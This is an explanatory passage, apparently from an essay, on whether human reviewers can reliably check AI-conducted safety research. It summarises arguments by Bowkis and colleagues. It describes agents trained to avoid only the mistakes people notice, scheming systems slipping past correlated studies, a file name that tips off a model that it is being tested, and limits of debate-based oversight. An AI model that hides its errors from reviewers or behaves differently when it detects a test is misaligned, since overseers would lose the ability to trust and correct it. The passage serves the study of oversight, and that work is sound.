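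Training can make the remaining errors harder to find, because agents rewarded for research that looks right to people learn to avoid only the mistakes people notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the AI under examination that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

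Combining correct studies can be misleading too. Suppose a system is scheming, and each of ten studies has a 50% chance of failing to reveal it. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten fail when it is, that chance is at least 10%. A reviewer could check each study carefully and still be far too confident in the combined evidence.

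The plan also repeats the decision with each new generation. If each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations is about 18%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per assessment.

Of all these methods, this plan most clearly needs errors to be extremely rare at the highest stakes. It also lacks most of the conditions that help people turn effort into accuracy, because reviewers get little practice at such decisions and can't wait to see whether an approval was right. Safety reviewers would have far more expertise than the students in Nairobi, but they too could spend longer on an argument and still miss the mistake in it.

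Defenders can fairly reply that Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but don't measure how often reviewers would be wrong. Safety reviewers could also take months, repeat important experiments and hire outside teams to attack the conclusions, which nobody in the payment experiments could do. Research by people also contains hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this last point, but reply that scientists usually correct errors through later results, while mistakenly approving a dangerous system might leave no chance to correct the error.

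One proposed remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI help and a structured procedure to let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until their disagreement comes down to a point a person can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if the smaller questions really are easier. But some of them would still require difficult judgements, and existing procedures don't show how to combine answers that could all be wrong for the same reason. Another remedy is to train agents on tasks people can check and hope they also do well on the rest, but someone would have to judge their work on the harder tasks to confirm that they do.

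Researchers can measure some of these errors before so much depends on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide mistakes in research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving non-experts problems that only experts can judge, and testing which kinds of help bring their answers closer to the experts'. These tests would show how often reviewers miss errors that somebody already knows about. Reviewers could miss a larger share of the errors that no expert has recognised.
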